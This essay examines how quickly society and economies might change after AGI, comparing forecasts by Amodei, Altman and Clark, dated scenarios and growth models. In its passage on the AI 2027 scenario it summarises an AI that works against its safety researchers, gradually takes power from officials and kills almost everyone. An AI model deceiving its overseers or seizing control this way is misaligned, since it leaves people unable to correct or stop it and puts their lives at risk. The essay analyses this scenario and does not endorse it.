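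Mowshowitz, though a critic of Altman, also defends Altman's vagueness about politics. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would name the new policies a much richer world could consider. Mowshowitz replies that many of them would force people to trade away things they hold sacred, so anyone who names them before the choice is unavoidable invites attack and gains nothing. On this view, a writer could expect a radically different social contract and still have good reason to describe it only as gradual.

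### How the authors' views have changed

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still expects a century of progress in a decade, but he expects society to change faster and less comfortably. He predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argues that comparative advantage starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even a tiny cost of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit. He accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but thinks these delays "merely buy us time", since new companies can replace the slow ones. He writes that many social consequences may arrive a few years after the technology.

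Amodei also worries that democracy's implicit social contract could fail if the economy no longer needs most of the population. In culture, he imagines AI systems founding a religion with millions of converts, or telling people what to do and say at every moment. In 2024 he treated people's slowness mainly as a limit on how soon they would benefit from AI. He now also treats it as a source of harm, because workers and labour markets can't adjust as quickly as AI improves.

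The difference comes partly from his purpose in each essay. The first describes a future worth fighting for and the second describes dangers, so neither is his full forecast for society. A writer's purpose can greatly affect how fast an imagined society changes, even when the pace of science stays the same.

In an Oxford lecture in May 2026, published in *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the burden of proof on people who expect continuity: "Tell me how the world stays normal". He expects companies that run without people to be earning tens of millions of dollars by late 2027. If AI begins to improve itself, he thinks everything that used to take ten years might take one. His best evidence is Anthropic, where the way people work changes radically every three or four months and some people change roles several times a year. An AI company is the most likely place to see such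 rapid change, so the example shows that an organisation can change this fast, but not that a hospital or a ministry will.

Clark follows the lecture with a short story in which family life moves at its usual speed. Two parents put their dying daughter into a suspended sleep, then raise her brother and go on holidays while AI transforms the world. Wars happen elsewhere, and the family gets through the financial upheavals without losing their home. By the time machines can heal her, her brother is a young adult, and she laughs at how old everyone looks. The story is about lost time, so a child has to grow up in it. Its ordinary pace probably doesn't mean that Clark overlooked fast change, since he had just described ten years of change happening in one.

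In July 2026 Altman said that the world was now in the singularity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. A month later he admitted that he had been wrong about how quickly people would change. According to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), he told the podcaster David Senra that the economy "just has so much inertia", and that this would make the transition "smoother and slower".

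Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. Three years later he was still clicking through his email and copying and pasting text himself, although he had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Fore's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (2026), he complained in October that young people were stuck on what "was cool five years ago".

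These remarks count against his 2025 claim that people would "assimilate new tools quickly". They give some support to his claim that social change would be gradual, and they add a cause missing from the essay, which is that people and firms keep buying and working as they did before.

But this inertia may not last decades. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, so it suggests a starting estimate of about ten years, or less if AI can organise its own adoption. That estimate covers the use of AI at work, and laws could take longer to catch up.

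OpenAI has begun to plan for political change on a larger scale. At an OpenAI forum in April 2026, Altman and two colleagues discussed the need for institutions to prepare before people fully feel the effects of AI. Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the central question for the company's new Strategic Futures team is "how should free society be restructured" to preserve individual rights and agency.

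In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. In an interview released on 6 December, Altman said the world was only "on the eve of the singularity". According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he also said AI's ability to improve itself would need limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. Eighteen months earlier, he had written that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and had proposed no limit on its speed.

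## Do detailed scenarios keep the same slow timescales?

Amodei and Altman give few dates for social change, so the pace of their imagined societies is hard to measure. It is easier to measure in dated scenarios, which describe the future year by year or month by month. A reader can count how long it takes after AGI arrives for a government, an economy or a daily habit to change.

### The last century in ten years

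Such dates can be compared with a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, within the decade after 1925. The moon landing of July 1969, which came about 44.5 years after the start of 1925, would instead come after about 4.45 years, in mid-1929.

In this version of history, pilots first fly nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Diplomats create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. When the European empires break up, 30 countries gain independence within a year.

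In one imagined scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine, the captain wrongly believes that war has begun, and an officer named Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to stop him from launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen quite differently and taken far more risk.

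But the shorter crisis would be no more dangerous if everyone also thought ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore correct the thought experiment with "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people and many institutional schedules mostly don't. They compare this to being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The correction matters most for procedures of fixed length. Suppose technology advances ten times as fast but American presidents keep their four-year terms. A president who took office in March 1925 would start with the technology of 1927 and leave with that of 1967. Voters who chose that president before penicillin, nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and communications satellites would have one presidential election to respond to all four.

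MacAskill and Moorhouse include decolonisation, feminism and the spread of human rights among the century's developments, but their thought experiment can't show which of these would follow quickly from faster technology and which needed the full hundred years. The comparison with sleep may also exaggerate the problem, since people could leave AI advisers working while they slept. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advisers might help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules to slow decisions down.

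### How soon society changes after AGI

Four works show how widely scenario writers differ. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI that escapes human control. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025) imagines a slower change involving today's AI companies. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It recommends a course of action rather than predicting one, and in it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *The Age of Em* (Robin Hanson, 2016) describes a society of "ems", scans of human brains running as software.

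These works are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how common any pace is. The table counts time from the first announcement of AGI, if the work has one. Which change is the first major one is a matter of judgement.

| Work | AGI arrives | Government | Economy | Daily custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | July 2027 | 3 months: officials join a committee overseeing OpenBrain | Up to a year: AI begins to transform the economy and people lose their jobs | Same month: 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend |
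| *A History of the Future* | 2027 | 1 year in the EU, 6 in the US: laws to protect human incomes | About 4 years: US growth reaches 5% | 2 years online; about 8 at home, with household robots |
| *AI 2040* | Early to mid-2030s | Before AGI: a US–China agreement | About the same time: output roughly doubles each year | Within a few years: 8% of Americans do paid work |
| *The Age of Em* | No date | No date | Weeks or months: output doubles | No date |

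The length of these waits depends on the starting year. In *A History of the Future*, OpenAI announces AGI in 2027, but around 2030 the best models are still about as good as people at long tasks with unclear goals, so people make the real strategic decisions. Counting from 2030 would cut the wait for the American law from six years to three, and the wait for faster growth from four years to one.

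### Institutions that remain but stop deciding

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI research speeding up more than government does. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes a year's worth of AI research progress every week. The company's safety researchers find signs that it is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. The government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company the same month, which is very fast by normal standards. But in even two weeks of deliberation, the AI would make two more years of progress. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

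In that ending, the president, Congress and the regulators stay in place but gradually lose control. By mid-2028, officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations. New medicines appear every week, and the US drug regulator reviews them faster than ever, though still "excruciatingly" slowly. By 2029, leaders and managers only pretend to do their jobs. In mid-2030, three years after the announcement of AGI, the AI kills almost everyone. A reader who checked only whether the old institutions still existed would think politics had hardly changed, even though people had lost nearly all their power within about a year.

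Since publication, the authors have revised their dates, mostly the one for when very capable AI arrives. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. In July 2025, the team made its median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers another year and a half later. A November note explains that 2027 had been the most likely single year for AGI, but that the authors' medians were later.

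How long society has to react once AGI exists depends more on the pace of AI progress, which the authors are unsure about, than on how late it starts. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, but they think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. It could therefore take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years, enough time for at least one presidential election.

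### Reasons for delay

*A History of the Future*, by L Rudolf L, describes slower change. AI can do most office work by the late 2020s, but managers want to keep their teams large, and firms that lay off many people sometimes find they have lost someone with essential knowledge. Online campaigns also punish companies for mass layoffs. Robots improve more slowly than software because they have to collect data in the physical world. In the late 2020s, AI only about doubles the pace of progress in robotics.

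American elections take place on schedule in 2028 and 2032. After the second, Congress passes the PROSPER Act, which divides the consumer robot business into local territories, most with 30,000 to 150,000 people. A man in a small Arizona city might take out a government loan, buy ten plumbing robots and hire them out to his neighbours. AI does the planning and accounting, but he counts as a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient. The law passes six years after the announcement of AGI and adapts an existing model, the car dealership, to robots.

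Customs change more than laws do. Charm and conformity replace intellect as sources of status, hundreds of thousands of small groups follow ideologies created with AI, and ambitious people try to marry into the few families that own valuable assets. Medicine changes more slowly because clinical trial rules delay the biotechnology revolution until the late 2030s.

Production then outpaces political change. Robots do the work of about a billion people in 2035, 3 billion in 2036, 15 billion in 2037 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. The yearly multiple rises from three to more than seven, so growth is faster than exponential. By 2040, the world's manufacturing output is over a thousand times its 2025 level. People by then make almost no important decisions about where the world is going, so politics stays slow only as long as human decisions still matter.

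One commenter on the scenario objected that AI progress seems to slow mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that the AI keeps improving, but that some research still needs expensive experiments and almost nothing else is limited by a lack of intelligence. The commenter expected a robot economy comparable to grass within a year or two, while L Rudolf L seemed to have it doubling about once a year for decades. Another comment puts the doubling time of grass or algae at a week or less. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year and ten weeks at one a week. Both sides understand compounding but disagree about how long each doubling would take.

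### Change before AGI

Some scenarios have governments and economies changing before AGI arrives. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, from November 2025, AI becomes the most important social issue and unemployment reaches 7–8% between 2030 and 2032. AI doesn't surpass the best human programmers until 2032. Counting from that milestone would leave out these earlier changes.

Governments act even earlier in *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI jointly and inspect each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s they stop making AI more capable once it roughly matches the best human experts, and spend years learning how to make stronger systems safe. Around 2040, they give AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders still make everyday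 policy.

Ordinary life changes much sooner. In 2033, the American government begins paying every citizen a $25,000 annual dividend. Because the dividend depends on how much computing power the world produces, it reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for rapidly falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase, or one doubling every four months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the share of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s at only 8%. The authors consider this a slowdown, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that they were "not exactly de-growthers".

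But the fast politics in *AI 2040* is largely an assumption. As Alexander explains, the scenario stipulates that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically. It does offer a mechanism, in which trustworthy AI forecasters help voters and politicians see where each policy would lead. But *AI 2040* doesn't show that governments could act this quickly, only that they would need to.

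### A society of faster minds

*The Age of Em* departs furthest from ordinary timescales. Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the em economy doubles roughly every month. The era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. Hanson describes em society in detail, including its firms, cities, friendships and religion, but says much less about the transition to it.

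This economy would seem slow to the ems. At a thousand times human speed, an em would experience about 83 years in a month, so output would double roughly once in a human lifetime, whereas today's economy doubles in about 23 years. Two calendar years would give a typical em about 2,000 years of experience, enough for long careers, old institutions and gradual changes in custom. Em society could therefore change at a human pace, measured in the ems' own time.

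Ordinary people would miss almost all of it. To use MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison, a thousandfold difference in speed would be like being awake for one minute a day. Hanson expects most humans to live away from the em cities and depend on investments or other income from the em economy, since they can't compete for jobs. Similarly, the most advanced AIs in *AI 2027* experience a century during the first six months of 2028. A writer can describe slow social change in such a world without misunderstanding exponential growth, but has to make clear whose experience of time the description follows.

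AI has so far come from trained models rather than brain scans, so Hanson's particular society now looks unlikely. The arithmetic would still apply to any group of minds that thought much faster than people and made its own decisions.

### How the form affects the pace

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* that offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful and plausible visions of 2045. It received entries from 144 teams in 44 countries. The rules required AGI to have existed for at least five years by then, so it arrives by 2040 in every entry. They set no minimum time between AGI and the first new law, job or custom.

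The rules did fix much of the politics, however. They required a steady if uneasy balance of power between the United States, the European Union and China, with no major wars or other global catastrophes along the way. They also required AI to be transforming the world "sector by sector". An entry may therefore keep today's great powers only because its author followed the rules.

The format also encouraged an even pace. Entrants wrote a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for each year from 2022 to 2045, so even those who expected most of the change to come in the last five years had to come up with events for every earlier year. Each team also wrote two short stories about a day in one person's life, and a single day leaves little room to show institutions changing.

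Even so, some winning entries imagined radical change. *To Light*, Mako Yass's first-place entry, includes immortality drugs and technology that merges people with machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine a World* podcast calls it one of the most complete transformations in the contest. Immortality alone would unsettle customs around careers, marriage and inheritance. *Core Central*, which won second prize, came from a team at the Cambridge research centre CSER and a partner institute. It changes government more than the human body, putting a single AGI system at the centre of how the world runs. The podcast's episode on it asks whether such a system would take the world beyond nation states.

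In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding*, Wagner contrasts the "wild sci-fi" of other entries with the sensible, professional tone of one by a seven-person team, apparently *Core Central*. Wagner was a contestant recommending favourites and did not analyse the entries systematically, so his comparison can't show how many finalists kept familiar laws, jobs or customs.

Among these works, stories about individuals usually keep human timescales, because a character has to grow up, work or raise a family at a speed that readers can follow. Clark's story about the sleeping daughter does this, although he expects very fast change. Chronicles that track research speed or robot production are more likely to abandon human timescales, as *AI 2027* does. Both groups have exceptions. *To Light* was required to include stories about individual lives, but it also depicts a transformed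 human body. *A History of the Future* describes billions of robots but keeps American elections on their usual schedule.

A story's pace also doesn't always match its author's forecast. One contest entrant told *Imagine a World* that AGI would probably progress much more slowly than in their entry. The entrant thought it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop that fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive, but a hopeful story set in 2045 needed both.

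## What would 20 to 30 percent annual growth mean for everyday life?

Many of these imagined futures depend on an economic growth rate. In Amodei's best case for poor countries, output grows by 20% a year, and in *AI 2040* it roughly doubles annually. Such rates are hard to picture, so the table shows how many times larger an economy becomes over periods people already plan around.

| | 2% a year | 20% a year | 30% a year |
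|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 35 years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Four-year term of office | 1.08 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 18-year childhood | 1.4 | 27 | 112 |
| 30-year mortgage | 1.8 | 237 | 2,620 |

The first column is close to what rich countries are used to. Conversable Economist (2026) puts the average annual growth of American income per person since 1870 at about 2%. At that rate, the economy grows by about 8% over a four-year presidential term, which many voters wouldn't notice. At 30%, it nearly triples in the same period. The gap between economies growing at 20% and 30% also widens with time. If they start at the same size, the faster-growing one is about eleven times as large by the end of a 30-year mortgage.

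Small errors in the doubling time compound. Harford (2025) writes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that at 20% growth children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents. He seems to have assumed three doublings a decade, or nine in thirty years, which gives a multiple of 512. But the doubling time at 20% growth is 3.8 years, so there are fewer than eight doublings in thirty years, and the correct multiple is 237.

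In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson uses familiar events to illustrate explosive growth of 30% a year. Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to bring electricity to their factories and homes. With growth ten times as fast, that would take seven years. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would take four years. Davidson adds that some fields, such as fundamental physics, could keep their present pace if others sped up enough to make up the difference. A writer can therefore combine 30% growth with slow-moving courts or unchanged weddings, as long as enough of the economy grows faster than 30%.

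### Growth today and in East Asia

Measured growth is far below these rates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. At 30% a year, it would have risen by 6.8%.

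One strong quarter is weak evidence that growth is accelerating. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows the rate rising from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then falling to 0.2% by the fourth. The BEA also revises its figures. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, compared with a later figure of 2.2%.

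Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building and equipping data centers raised US GDP by a total of about 0.3% from mid-2024, when the boom began, to the third quarter. An economy growing by 30% a year would gain as much in about four days. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Data center spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports. Including the stock market boom, which encourages shareholders to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

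Furman's simulation leaves out productivity gains from using AI, which would have to be the main source of explosive growth. He thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

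The closest precedent for very fast growth is East Asia. Japan grew by nearly 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, China grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1980, and South Korea grew almost as fast. A South Korean farmer's daughter could grow up in a house without electricity and raise her own children in a high-rise flat. Between 1960 and 1990, the share of South Koreans living in cities rose from less than 30% to about 75%, and the average number of children per woman fell from about six to fewer than two.

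Politics changed much less predictably. South Korea moved from military-backed rule to competitive presidential elections in 1987, while Japan kept the same governing party from 1955 to 1993 and the Chinese Communist Party never gave up power.

Growth of 10% a year multiplies output by about 17 in thirty years. At 30%, that takes eleven years, so the farmer's daughter would see it all before she left school. Some of the Korean changes couldn't happen that fast, because they consisted of daughters living differently from their mothers. The East Asian countries were also catching up with richer ones and could copy existing technology. As Harford points out, even 7% growth would be new for the world's richest economies.

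### One household over ten years

A hypothetical couple together earn 60,000 a year, have 20,000 in savings and pay 20,000 a year on a fixed-rate mortgage. The man's mother lives on a pension of 20,000, and the couple's daughter is eight. In this example, average prices stay the same so that the figures remain comparable. The couple's next ten years depend on how much of the growth reaches their wages.

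| Growth of output | Growth of wages | Income after ten years | Mortgage payment as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 73,000 | 27% |
| 20% | 20% | 372,000 | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 827,000 | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 156,000 | 13% |
| 30% | 0% | 60,000 | 33% |

The last row has a precedent in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen found that real wages stagnated in that period even as output per worker rose (described in IMF, 2025). If wages caught up ten times faster this time, the couple would wait only a few years, but if catching up depended on slower processes, such as organising unions or changing tax laws, they could wait for the rest of their daughter's childhood.

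Suppose, though, that wages keep pace with 30% growth. If the mortgage began as a 30-year loan at 5%, the couple still owe about 250,000 after ten years, but that is now less than four months' income. Over the same period their savings, if they keep them in cash, fall from four months' income to nine days'.

If the mother's pension rises only with average prices, it falls from a third of the couple's income to a fortieth. It still buys the same general basket of goods, but less of other people's time. If a carer charges 20 an hour now and carers' pay rises with everyone else's, an hour will cost 276 in ten years. Her pension would then pay for 73 hours of care a year, down from 1,000 now, unless a robot could do the job. Linking pensions to wages would protect her only if the adjustments were frequent. If the government reviewed pensions every five years, hers would drop to about a quarter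 of its intended value just before each review.

The daughter finishes school at 18 in an economy nearly fourteen times larger than when she was eight. By Davidson's comparison, she has lived through about a hundred years of technological and economic progress in that decade, taught mostly by people who trained before it started. If she then begins a four-year apprenticeship, the economy will nearly triple again before she qualifies. If electrification had taken seven years, an apprentice who began by learning to maintain steam-powered machinery would have qualified when the change was more than half over. Several short courses would be safer than one long one, if employers and licensing bodies accepted them. Her parents would have to make similar choices in their forties, while supporting a family.

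### What would happen to interest rates?

Fast growth would probably make borrowing expensive. People who expect to be much richer soon have good reason to borrow now and little reason to save, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Economists usually describe this with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and *g* is the yearly growth of spending per person. *ρ* (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it comes later. *θ* (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if *θ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *θ* is 2.

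Like the rule of 70, this approximation works best at low rates. The exact version for yearly rates is 1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*θ*. With *ρ* at 1%, it gives these interest rates:

| Growth | *θ* = 1 | *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 21% | 45% |
| 30% | 31% | 71% |

The rule assumes that people foresee the growth and share in it. If wages stagnated, most households would have no higher future income to borrow against, though shareholders would.

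Even at the lower interest rate of 31%, ordinary mortgages would become impractical. A neighbour who also earns 60,000 and can spare 20,000 a year could pay the interest on a loan of only about 64,000. If a lender let her payments rise with her wages, starting at 20,000 and growing by 30% a year, she could borrow about 397,000 over thirty years. But her early payments wouldn't cover the interest, so her debt would grow. If growth stopped after five years, she would owe about 1.26 million, and the interest alone would exceed her income of 223,000.

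Savers would do much better than borrowers. In an account paying 31%, the couple's 20,000 would grow to about 305,000 in ten years and still be worth about four months' income. But people who already owned long-term bonds would lose heavily. If the market rate rose to 31%, a 30-year bond paying 3% would lose about 90% of its value, which would hurt any pension fund that relied on selling such bonds.

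The effect on shares is less clear, because higher profits would raise their prices and higher interest rates would lower them. *From Steam Engines to Superintelligence*, Erickson's summary of a feature in *The Economist*, notes that bond yields had not moved despite the impressive results of ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. This suggests that investors did not expect explosive growth soon. We can't tell from yields whether they had good reasons for that or had failed to think about compounding.

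### Working less and buying slower things

Davidson (2021) concludes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Dietrich Vollrath, an economist who reviewed the study, put the chance close to zero, even if AI could replace people at every task. He gave perhaps a 20% chance to explosive growth in productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. In his view, people could become vastly better at producing things without choosing to produce vastly more.

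People might work less as productivity grows. If productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, pay would grow by 10% a year. Someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35 and could retire or work 15 hours a week. If people cut back on work and equipment fast enough, output wouldn't rise at all.

But this could not hold output down for long. To cancel productivity growth of 30%, people would have to use about 23% less labour and equipment each year. A 40-hour week would shrink to 11 hours after five years and three hours after ten, leaving little more to cut.

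Vollrath's other reason is that people want a mixture of things. When one product becomes much cheaper to make, they buy somewhat more of it but spend most of the savings on something else. His example has productivity growing by 50% a year for one product and 10% for another. If people always buy the two in equal amounts and each takes half of the work at first, total output grows by 27% in the first year but by less than 12% in the tenth. By then the fast-improving product needs only 4% of the work, so making it more efficiently saves almost no work, and total growth falls towards the slower product's 10%.

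Davidson replied that most of the world is far from having enough. Average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so catching up would multiply output sixfold. Vollrath accepted this but said that at 30% growth people wouldn't stay poor for long. A sixfold rise would take about seven years.

Davidson also pointed to people with 10 to 1,000 times the average American income as evidence that demand could rise much further. Vollrath said that Jeff Bezos has roughly 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Very rich people invest most of their income, and some of what they buy, such as a hand-spun suit, appeals to them partly because it takes so much labour to make.

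Davidson argued that people could stop working without reducing output if AI-controlled robots replaced them. Vollrath thought this would probably be true eventually, but asked how many robot servants one family could use.

Davidson's best replies are about things people may never have enough of. Countries competing for power might spend more on their armed forces as weapons became easier to make, and people might want enormous numbers of robots and AI systems for medical research. Vollrath agreed with both points. He was unsure how far productivity could rise before demand held it back. He accepted that the limit might be 100 or 1,000 times today's level, but expected reaching it to take decades or centuries. At 30% a year, a hundredfold rise takes nearly 18 years, so a limit that high would allow a long period of explosive growth.

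Output may also be a poor measure of how people live during such a period. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians combine goods by weighting each by its price, but a new product has no earlier price. If a pill cured dementia in 2036, no amount of money could have bought it in 2026. "Fourteen times richer" would therefore describe the change in the couple's lives only loosely.

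Benjamin Jones, another economist who reviewed the report, accepts that growth has accelerated before but finds 30% very hard to imagine. He writes that 25 years of it would make people 1,000 times richer. He rounded the doubling time down to 2.5 years, which gives ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. Without the rounding, people would be about 706 times richer. Jones estimates that American income per person is now about 100 times what people need to avoid starvation, so he compares his thousandfold increase to repeating all the economic gains of human history ten times over. Using 706 would reduce that to about seven times, which hardly weakens his point.

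Jones also doubts that people would allow such rapid change. Replacing air travel with something 1,000 times more productive would require new infrastructure and make existing aircraft and pilots' skills nearly worthless. Aircraft owners and pilots would probably try to block it, as people threatened by new technology already do at ordinary growth rates. The couple in the example might want the higher wages and still vote to protect their jobs.

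Davidson answered that incomes could rise enormously without much rebuilding. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year, about 100 times the average world income. Raising everyone to that level would take about 18 years at 30% growth. AI could also provide expert medical advice, legal help and teaching without large changes to infrastructure. If the law required a human professional, AI could do most of the work and the professional could approve it.

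Davidson's example of expert advice is more convincing than his example of millionaires. People who spend $1 million a year buy houses in the best locations and a lot of other people's time, and not everyone can have those. AI can give expert advice to any number of people if there are enough computers to run it. But once that advice became cheap, Vollrath's argument would apply, and people would spend their money on other things. The family could have an excellent doctor and tutor available at any hour while measured output grew only modestly.

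## Would physical and economic bottlenecks hold growth down?

Vollrath and Benjamin Jones doubted that people would want or allow growth of 30% a year. Growth could also fall short because some part of production can't speed up.

### From automated labour to explosive growth

Firms can build more machines as they get richer, but they can't build more workers. A standard model of the economy puts this as

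*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.35 × *L*^0.65,

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour and *A* is technology. The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, about 35% and 65% in American business since 1950. Doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 27%, because there aren't enough people to use them.

If AI systems and robots could do all the work, firms could buy labour as they now buy machines. Doubling both labour and machines would double output, and the extra output would pay for the next doubling. AI could also do research, which would raise *A*. If the research done during each doubling raised *A* by 10%, doubling the inputs would multiply output by 2.2.

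Davidson set out this argument in his 2021 report. For most of history, he argued, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. The loop broke when people grew richer and began to have fewer children, and AI workers could restore it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the argument in 2023 and put the chance of AI producing growth of 30% a year this century at about even. Their summary, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, names regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI as the best reasons for doubt.

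Even if machines replaced workers, growth would still depend on how much people reinvest. Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that capital is worth 2.5 times a year's output and loses 5% of its value a year to wear. If people invest 20% of output, capital grows by 8% a year before wear and 3% after it. If they invested 80%, it would grow by 27% after wear. At present, investing that much would be wasteful because nobody would be free to run the new machines.

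Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. But the supply of labour is changing fastest in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast.

### Thinking time and waiting time

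Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two spent on unavoidable waiting, such as leaving a material under stress to see whether it cracks. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the project takes 2 + 8/*s* years. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the total to about 2.1 years. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 2 years, so faster thinking can never make it more than five times as fast.

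Suppose a project takes ten years, eight spent thinking and two spent waiting. Halving the wait would save a year, a tenth of the total. If AI made the thinking 100 times faster, that same year would be almost half of the time remaining, while making the thinking another ten times faster would save only 26 days. People would therefore have much more reason to shorten the wait, and a delay that nobody has tried to reduce may be less fixed than it looks.

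### Weak links

A similar limit applies to inputs that firms use together. How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the relative price of one input falls by 10%, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are poor substitutes, so the scarcer one holds output back.

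For two equally important inputs *X*₁ and *X*₂ and an elasticity of σ, economists usually write output as

*Y* = (½*X*₁^*m* + ½*X*₂^*m*)^(1/*m*), where *m* = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 0.5, *m* is −1, and the formula becomes *Y* = 2 / (1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂). If both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. Multiplying the first input by 1,000 raises output to 2 / 1.001, which is just under 2.

| Elasticity | Output if one input grows 1,000-fold | Output if that input is unlimited |
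|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to the tasks that make up the economy, which they call weak links. They use an elasticity of 0.3, because most studies find that machines and workers substitute poorly and they expect tasks to substitute for each other even less well. They also point out that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people now spend a smaller share of their income on far more of it.

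If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, making AI infinitely productive at the cognitive tasks that account for a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth. If AI were infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, output would be about 3.6 times as large. An economy growing 30% a year would reach that limit in five years.

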